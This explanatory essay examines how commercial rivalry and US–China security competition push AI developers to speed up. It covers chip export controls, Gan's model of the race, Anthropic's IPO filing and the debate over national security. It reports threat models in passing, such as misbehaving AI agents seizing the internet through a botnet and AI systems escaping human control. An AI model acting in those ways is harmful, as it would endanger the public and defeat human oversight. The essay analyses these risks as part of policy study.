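# Economic competition and security concerns as reasons to speed up AI development

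## Who is competing, and over what

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often give competition as their reason for moving fast. A company may fear losing customers and investors to another company, while a government may fear that a rival state will gain a military advantage. Both may argue that someone more reckless would otherwise take the lead. Yet many of the people who give these reasons also think AI could cause a catastrophe.

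Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he nonetheless called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He asks instead for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

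People at rival companies describe the same problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's September essay, though his own company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

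### Two contests under one name

The phrase "AI race" runs together a contest between companies and a contest between states.

AI companies compete for customers, investors and researchers. Most of the leading companies are American, so an American developer's closest competitor is usually also American. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto describes OpenAI as Anthropic's main rival and doubts that anyone else will catch up with the two.

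States compete over AI for military, intelligence and economic power, and the main competitors are the United States and China. President Donald Trump insists that the United States must not lose the AI race to China, according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. The Chinese government has announced that it intends to lead the world in AI by 2030.

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at Cambridge University, argues that people confuse competition between AI companies with competition between countries because they project the first onto the second. Competition between the leading companies is close to zero-sum, since a customer who moves to one leaves another. The essay calls the projection misleading because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and can raise growth in many countries at once. This reasoning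 fits economic growth better than it fits weapons, because a military advantage is always an advantage over somebody. It still shows that "winning" means different things for companies and countries, since the United States gets no further ahead of China when Anthropic takes a large customer from OpenAI.

The contests also differ in who could stop them. Congress can pass a law that binds every developer in the United States, but restraint between the United States and China would need an agreement and a way to check that each side keeps it, because no legislature can bind both governments. Amodei's September plan has separate steps for this reason. He proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, with government help where the law gets in the way, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

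### Economic, security and safety motives

An economic motive is the wish for revenue, market share, investment or national prosperity from AI. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry's promises to regulate itself, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion total addressable market as it prepared for a stock-market listing. A total addressable market is all the revenue a company could in principle compete for.

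A security motive is the wish to gain a military, intelligence or cyber advantage from AI, or to deny one to a rival state. When the US government announced its first broad restrictions on AI chips, Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said his goal was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications away from China's military, intelligence and security services (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022).

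A safety motive is the wish to prevent catastrophic accidents, misuse or loss of control of AI systems. Much of the technical work this motivates concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Anthropic, for instance, gave safety as a reason for its promise to let outside evaluators check its safety practices with the kind of access its own employees have.

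Both motives are found in government and in business. Governments want growth, military advantage or both, according to Quartz, and Amodei, a company executive, makes arguments about authoritarian states. In US law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 links the two motives by treating American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing as a requirement of national security. On that view, a chip company's commercial strength is a security matter whatever its chips are used for.

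### What each company sells

The companies are easier to follow by product than by nationality. Several of them sell more than one thing.

| Product | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Huawei |
| Rented computing capacity ("cloud") | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Alibaba, Huawei |
| Advanced AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot |

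Everything else in this competition depends on chips. Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs the chips that most developers want, and AMD is its main American competitor. Neither company manufactures its own chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, which affects the reach of US law.

Cloud companies buy hundreds of thousands of chips, install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. Their biggest customers include frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These developers usually earn money by selling subscriptions or charging other businesses for each use of a model, though Meta's income comes mostly from advertising.

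Suppliers also invest in their customers. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and sells it computing capacity. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing capacity to it. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and xAI, which spend heavily on Nvidia chips. Google's position is the most complicated because it designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business and trains the Gemini models, which makes it an investor in Anthropic as well as its supplier and competitor.

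In China, the telecommunications equipment maker Huawei designs the Ascend chips, the best-known domestic alternative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek and Moonshot are young companies that focus on AI models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, trains the Qwen models and has invested in Moonshot. These companies' best models trail the best American ones, though analysts disagree about how far.

All three Chinese developers have released powerful open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough compute can download, run and modify the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and give customers access only through their own services or their cloud partners.

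Developers can reproduce some of a closed model's ability by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it can give a weaker model part of a stronger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when others distil their models without permission. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation.

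A company's place in the table affects how it sees China. DeepSeek is a potential customer for Nvidia and a competitor for Anthropic.

### How a chip export control works

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. AI chips are dual-use because the same chip can train a chatbot or help simulate a missile.

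Relatively few dual-use exports need a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the requirement depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, what the buyer will do with it and who the buyer is. For an AI chip, the exporter works through roughly these steps:

1. Look up the chip on the Commerce Control List, where BIS sets out performance thresholds, and see whether the chip reaches them.
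2. If it does, check whether that entry requires a licence for the destination country.
3. Check the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that the US government considers a risk. Sales to them can need a licence even when the same sale to a neighbour would not.
4. If any of these checks turns up a requirement, apply to BIS and wait for a decision before shipping.

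BIS then judges the application under a published review policy. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect approval unless officials find a reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no default. Under a presumption of denial, the default is refusal, which some lawyers describe as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

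These rules apply to chips from Taiwanese factories too. US controls cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of American content. Under "foreign direct product" rules, they also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment.

### The rules of October 2022

Before 2022, US chip controls on China mostly worked by naming companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the first Trump administration put Huawei and other firms on the Entity List. This method left unlisted companies free to buy the same chips. From the American point of view, China's strategy of "military-civil fusion" made the problem worse. It aims to move technology freely between civilian industry and the armed forces, so an exporter may have no way of knowing where a chip will end up.

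On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added an export control based on the chip and the destination country, whoever the buyer was. Exporters now needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and watch its own citizens.

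The rule caught a chip only if it met two conditions together. The first concerned computing power:

score = (trillions of operations per second) × (length in bits of the numbers in each operation)

The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The score multiplies speed by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot lower it just by quoting speed at a different precision. Nvidia rates its A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992.

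The other condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so a slow connection makes a large cluster less useful.

BIS restricted chip-making equipment in the same package, since China could otherwise have replaced the missing imports with its own production. Exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that make logic chips (which perform calculations) of certain advanced designs at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, and BIS set similar limits for two types of memory chip.

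The export control covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia soon made two versions for China, the A800 and H800, that were exempt because their connection speed was cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The Congressional Research Service notes that DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

### The rules of October 2023

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap by dropping the connection test. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that a chip now needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density". The computing score is now called total processing performance (TPP), and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

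According to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, a legal-news site, the strictest control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A small chip of 300 square millimetres reaches that density at a TPP of 1,776, far below 4,800. Without the density test, a buyer could have wired many such chips together to match the power of the large ones.

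BIS created a lighter procedure for chips just under these limits. The exporter notifies the government, which has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a full licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, are exempt from the main control if their TPP is below 4,800, though some high-end gaming chips still require notification.

Officials worried that Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries, so in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the licence requirement to further groups of countries, 43 countries in all by Mondaq's count. The presumption of denial applies to Macau and to the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For the other countries BIS presumes approval, which lets it see where chips are going without stopping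 ordinary trade. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country needs a licence wherever it takes delivery, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore.

The chip rule took effect on 17 November 2023. That month Nvidia announced another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. It is a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, so it is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. BIS has revised its policy several times since, and in January 2026 it moved Nvidia's more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.

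## How commercial rivalry rewards speed

Competition gives AI developers a reason to build stronger models quickly, even when their managers sincerely fear that haste could end in catastrophe. A company that speeds up keeps the benefit of arriving early, while everyone bears the added danger.

Suppose three equal companies each have a business worth $300 billion, and a catastrophe would wipe out all three. One of them can finish its next model a month sooner, but doing so raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That costs the industry $9 billion on average (1 percent of $900 billion), but it costs the company only $3 billion. If the head start wins $5 billion of business from the rivals, the company gains by speeding up. The rivals have the same incentive. If all three speed up, none of them gets a head start, but the chance of catastrophe rises by three percentage points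 and each company is $9 billion worse off on average.

The $6 billion that the first company left out of its calculation is a hazard externality, which is the part of the catastrophe risk from a developer's speed that the developer ignores because it falls on others. The $6 billion is an underestimate because it excludes the harm to everyone outside the three companies.

### Gan's model of the race

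Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantified this reasoning in a November 2026 working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Each company in the model divides its compute among serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research. A chip that is training a new model cannot serve customers at the same time. In the main scenario, a racing company puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months whatever it decides.

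The companies race through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates because better models help with the research. A company with a 50 percent research share finishes the period in 18 months and makes the second half of the progress in the last three. A company that halves its share to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months, only about four months later, because its compute keeps growing and it reaches each stage with more chips.

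Gan writes the danger at any moment as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the models, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. The term h(F) is the danger of having models that capable in use, and it builds up every month. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with speed. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds 1.03 to S and cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

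The cumulative hazard, H, is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the main scenario, H is 1.39 at full speed, so the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

A slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the risks of that level. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and Gan finds that even companies acting together would then choose not to slow down. The rest of the argument therefore depends on safety research being productive.

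### What a month of delay is worth

To compare the gain in safety with the cost of waiting, Gan defines the value of a month:

V(x) = H′(x) / τ(x)

Here x is the share of compute that goes into capability research. H′(x) is the extra cumulative hazard from raising that share slightly, and τ(x) is the number of months this saves. V is therefore the hazard that one more month of delay would avoid. At the racing share of 50 percent, V is 8.3 percent a month, so another month of delay would lower H by 0.083, which would reduce a 75 percent probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points.

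Whether anyone accepts this bargain depends on their hurdle, the smallest cut in hazard for which they will wait a month. The hurdle rises in three steps:

1. Under a common rule, all companies use the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint profits. Delay costs them only time. Gan assumes that profits lose 0.25 percent of their present value for each month that they arrive later, so the companies wait whenever a month cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 percent.
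2. A company that decides for itself can make only its own models safer, and with three companies those account for a third of the danger. It would give up a full month for a third of the safety, so its hurdle is three times as high, at 0.75 percent.
3. A company that waits also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize at the end of the race. This adds another 7.5 percent.

In symbols, with N companies and a monthly discount rate r:

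racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

The factor κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner, which Gan assumes is one half. With the κ used in the main scenario, a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

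The value of a month falls as companies slow down, so they keep slowing until it has dropped to their hurdle. A high hurdle stops them early. Gan also calculated what would happen with either the contest or the hazard externality removed:

| Situation | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
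| They race, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| They decide separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

In Gan's model, racing companies cross the takeoff period in 18 months, while companies under the common rule take 69 months. That rule nearly stops capability research, which is hard to imagine in practice, so Gan also looked for the best rule that delays arrival by at most a year. Under that rule, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent, still far below the 75 percent under racing.

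The contest's share of the difference depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest from the full race lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the distance to the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality is gone lowers the probability only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of that distance. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger in effect gives triple weight to every private reason to hurry.

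Gan repeated the calculation assuming that full speed carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. In that case, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second. The average is 44 percent, which is less than the hazard externality's share.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based the figures on judgment. Gan then chose κ so that the racing companies would pick the 50 percent research share that the scenario assumes. The contest's 7.5 percent is therefore what remained after the other two forces accounted for 0.75, and nobody has measured it in a real market. Gan acknowledges this. The calculation does support the more modest conclusion that impatience and the hazard externality could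 not by themselves make companies race this fast towards a danger this large.

In Gan's model, if the probability of disaster at full speed is below about 12 percent, companies put at least half their compute into capability research even when there is no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, though these are not directly comparable because they do not assume a full-speed takeoff. A company whose managers think the risk is small has reason to hurry even without a rival. The contest in Gan's model mainly explains why companies that say the danger is great hurry anyway.

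Gan also used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra and the simulation code, and reports having checked all of its output.

### More companies in the race

In Gan's model, each company hurries more when there are more companies. With two, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each puts in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81 percent. Each added company is another rival to take business from, and it also reduces the share of the total danger that any one company controls.

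These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same regardless of the number of companies. Gan also tried assuming that each new company adds a fixed amount of danger. Individual companies may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case from one company to five.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that more companies make the race more dangerous. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In Gan's model, each new company brings its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes into speed. The result is more credible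 because it holds in two models with different assumptions, though neither model is based on data about actual AI companies.

They also find that above a critical number of firms, every firm keeps racing even though it expects to lose on average by doing so. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win. This could be why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, because rules that also bind their rivals relieve the pressure to cut back on safety.

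The same model gives a reason to be cautious about limiting compute. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but in an industry with few firms they can also make it safer, because the firms spend some of those resources on safety.

### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

Gan finds one way to reach the common rule's pace without imposing the rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance every other company, so it would have to weigh all the danger its research added against a gain it shared with the others.

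Companies publish much less than Gan's result requires. They publish late and keep some research to themselves, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba fall short because they are finished products. Gan also takes the hazard to be AI systems escaping human control. Openness could worsen a separate danger, that criminals misuse published research.

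Restraint by a single company achieves much less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three companies cuts its research to the coordinated level of 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit bound all three. A milder cut, to 10 percent research, lowers the probability to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three had to make it. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each could gain by breaking it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, sets no limit on speed.

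In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly gets its competitors to slow down too, as UChicago Harris reports. In Gan's model with three companies, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times the value each would have without the prize, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's main scenario sits exactly on that boundary, so it doesn't show which reaction is more likely.

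*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence from a game in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's last move, which gives some support to leading by example. But players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and a company that slows down alone risks falling behind. Players in a stylised game do not answer to investors or regulators, so the result is better evidence of the temptation to develop unsafely than of what a board of directors would do.

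### Anthropic's bills

The companies in Gan's model compete only for the prize at the end, and the model does not include what they earn from customers along the way. Real developers have to pay for their chips before then. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the disclosure document that US law requires before such a sale of shares to the public.

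Anthropic has signed long contracts to rent chips and servers. The totals in press reports differ widely, mostly because reporters count different contracts. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives at least $417 billion in payments that Anthropic owes regardless of how its business does, and adds that the sum could nearly double with cancellable and planned contracts. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, relaying Reuters, gives at least $518 billion over ten years. About 80 percent of that, or roughly $414 billion, is in contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity, which is close to Yeni Şafak's $417 billion.

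One of the suppliers, Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, is also a competitor. Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026 ($16.8 billion in total), so this contract would take more than half of its monthly revenue at that level.

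Fixed bills do not by themselves force a company to do research faster. Anthropic could use the same chips to serve customers, and a common rule like Gan's would move compute in that direction. But Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. If the company stopped training for a year, it would owe the same payments with only old models to sell. The 80 percent figure probably overstates the danger, because many customers switch to the newest Claude when it appears but might have kept paying for the previous one. How many would have stayed depends on what rivals were offering.

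Anthropic's customers are also less bound by long-term commitments than Anthropic is. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), which reported on a leaked draft from September.

Anthropic is under pressure because its sales could fall while its payments stay the same. Those payments, $417 billion in total, equal nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026, but only about six at the pace of the third quarter. The company is not desperate, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as the newsletter thezvi notes from the filing. Outside shareholders will not be able to use their votes to force it to move faster, because the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes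 on ordinary matters.

### What Anthropic tells investors about its rivals

According to thezvi, Anthropic's central business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that produces the next AI. Anthropic claims in its filing for investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. It also warns that AI-assisted research could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", in a passage quoted by Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

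Anthropic's position on slowing down follows the same logic. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. In a passage quoted by Yeni Şafak, it told investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of rivals that don't take them. A company in Gan's model would reason the same way, because restraint by one company achieves only a fraction of the safety and reduces its chances of winning. But a company that didn't want to slow down could also make these statements.

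The contracts are better evidence than the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, because Anthropic has to pay for the contracts. Companies that go public commonly list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They also want to look attractive to investors, and thezvi believes that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

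Anthropic's sales also suggest that customers favor the company with the better model. Its revenue growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, which thezvi attributes partly to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. But growth of 45 percent in three months suggests that the market is not winner-take-all. Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and that the price of AI text processing has fallen by 97 percent since the end of 2024.

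If leads are that short-lived, the prize may be worth less than the companies think. In Gan's model, halving the importance of a head start cuts the research share from 50 to 8 percent and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. But companies act on the prize they expect, and investors who value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion must expect a large one.

### Can companies compete on safety?

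Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety, often calling this a "race to the top". One version of the argument relies on Anthropic's influence over the industry. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes the company's 2023 argument that a company can lead on safety only if it builds advanced models itself. Two years later Amodei hoped Anthropic's size would help it steer the industry, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Such influence requires Anthropic to stay near the front of AI development, so this is also an argument for keeping up the pace.

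One argument is that customers will pay for safety, which forces careless companies to improve or lose business. This has some merit. A bank does not want an AI agent that leaks its records or breaks into another company's systems. Leading companies will also sometimes accept a delay. The Los Angeles Times reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations. Customers also pay extra for some models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. Those customers may be paying for safety, but Anthropic's Claude also differs from the cheaper models in capability and reliability, and the spending figures do not show which of these qualities they are paying for.

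Customer demand for safety is likely to be weakest for the most severe risks. A customer who chooses a careful supplier gets an agent that is less likely to delete their files, but almost no protection from a catastrophe, which another company's model could still cause. Even a good reputation depends partly on other companies. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. A careful company would then suffer for another company's carelessness, which is a commercial form of the hazard externality.

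Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what customers could achieve by persuading every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If a common rule also governed the pace of development, it would fall to 4.1 percent. Customer pressure alone achieves less because the companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute. That would leave no compute for serving customers. No company with expenses like Anthropic's could afford to lose that revenue, so the real increase in capability research would probably be smaller.

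## National security as a reason for speed

American officials often cite competition with China as a reason not to slow AI development by law. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

Spelled out, the security argument has four premises:

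1. Advanced AI confers decisive power. In the strong version of the argument, AI would let its owner defeat any other state, even one with nuclear weapons. It would have to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, for example, or stop every missile in flight.
2. A rival state is pursuing it. The rival must want this kind of AI, and not just useful AI in general, and must have a real chance of building it soon.
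3. Being first yields a lasting advantage. The leader must stay ahead of copying, theft and sabotage for long enough to use its power.
4. The winner can control what it builds. The AI must do what its developers intend, and the people who command it must remain answerable to the country they serve.

If all four are true, a state that slows down risks ending up at its rival's mercy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the argument requires AGI to be feasible soon, since nobody has much reason to hurry today if it is far off.

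In the weak version of the argument, AI gives a state ordinary advantages such as better intelligence analysis, stronger cyber defences and a richer economy to pay for its army. This is much easier to believe. Such advantages are a good reason to invest in AI and stay competitive, but they hardly justify accepting a serious chance of catastrophe to gain them a few months earlier.

### The American argument in official words

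The strong version has some official support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, uses similar language but never uses the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". It opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this with the space race. In the White House's account, the country with the largest AI ecosystem wins, because it will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". On the government's *AI Action Plan* web page, the same sentence has "security" in place of "military".

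Most of the plan is economic policy. The White House wants fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, more electricity, more American chip factories and more exports of American AI to allies. Only two of the 30 policy sections deal specifically with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. One calls for the Defense Department to adopt AI "aggressively", automate its routine work and secure priority access to commercial computing capacity in a national emergency. The other calls for data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. Export controls serve both economic and security goals, since the White House says AI compute enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities".

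Parts of the plan also conflict with the strong version of the argument. The White House admits that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes AI hard to use in defence. It proposes research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control, so it does not assume that the United States can already control its models. It expects adversaries to have models with similar risks "in the near future", which implies a short American lead. It also encourages American developers to release open-weight models, which a Chinese laboratory can download as easily as an ally can. These policies are reasonable if the government wants the world to use American technology, but they would be odd if it expected a single decisive breakthrough.

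President Trump's replies to Amodei were less specific. He told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that "Whoever wins AI, wins," without saying whether he meant economic or military competition. Johnson more clearly called the loss of America's edge "a national security threat", though he also wanted "some guardrails", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Trump argued that winning would help to deal with AI's risks. A day later he dismissed the warnings as "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

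David Sacks, a presidential adviser who signed the Action Plan, took a different position. He told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, WYSO reports. This is hard to reconcile with Johnson's warning, because if OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, the United States would lose ground to China whether or not Congress had required it.

### Is Beijing racing for general AI?

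China's best-known current AI policy, the "AI+" initiative, promotes the wide use of AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August 2025. The targets are for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, in areas such as industry, science and public services. The initiative's aims are economic and administrative, and it has no section for the armed forces. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

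China also sets out military aims in other documents. The 2017 national AI plan, which set the goal of world leadership by 2030, also calls for military-civil fusion. The 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare" is coming. American claims that China wants military AI therefore have a basis in its own documents. But wanting AI in drones and command systems is different from trying to reach superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) before the United States does.

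Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little sign of that second aim. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they judge that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They argue that even the US government does not consistently act as though it were in such a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on powerful chips.

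Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a government that meant to surprise its rival would not announce it. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The weak version of the second premise therefore holds, but the strong version remains unproven. Americans could also make the strong version true by acting on it, because Beijing would have a reason to start racing if it concluded that Washington was racing for dominance.

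### War before anyone wins

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the strong version's main assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, and that a state would have to get past three dangers to win anything worth having.

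A race to build superintelligence could lead to war. Nuclear weapons discourage war between great powers because each side can answer an attack with enormous destruction. Suppose China believed that an American superintelligence would soon take away its ability to retaliate. It might then use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against American data centres and chip factories, and it would have to do so before the project was finished. If China could still deter the United States afterwards, the superintelligence would not have given the United States a decisive advantage.

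Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might hide its project, but Katzke and Futerman think the buildings, power use, supply chains and staff would give it away. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a very close race, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

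If Chinese agents can steal American AI research, the American lead disappears, but if they cannot, China has a stronger reason to attack. Tight security also tends to concentrate the work in fewer places, which makes it easier to destroy in a single strike.

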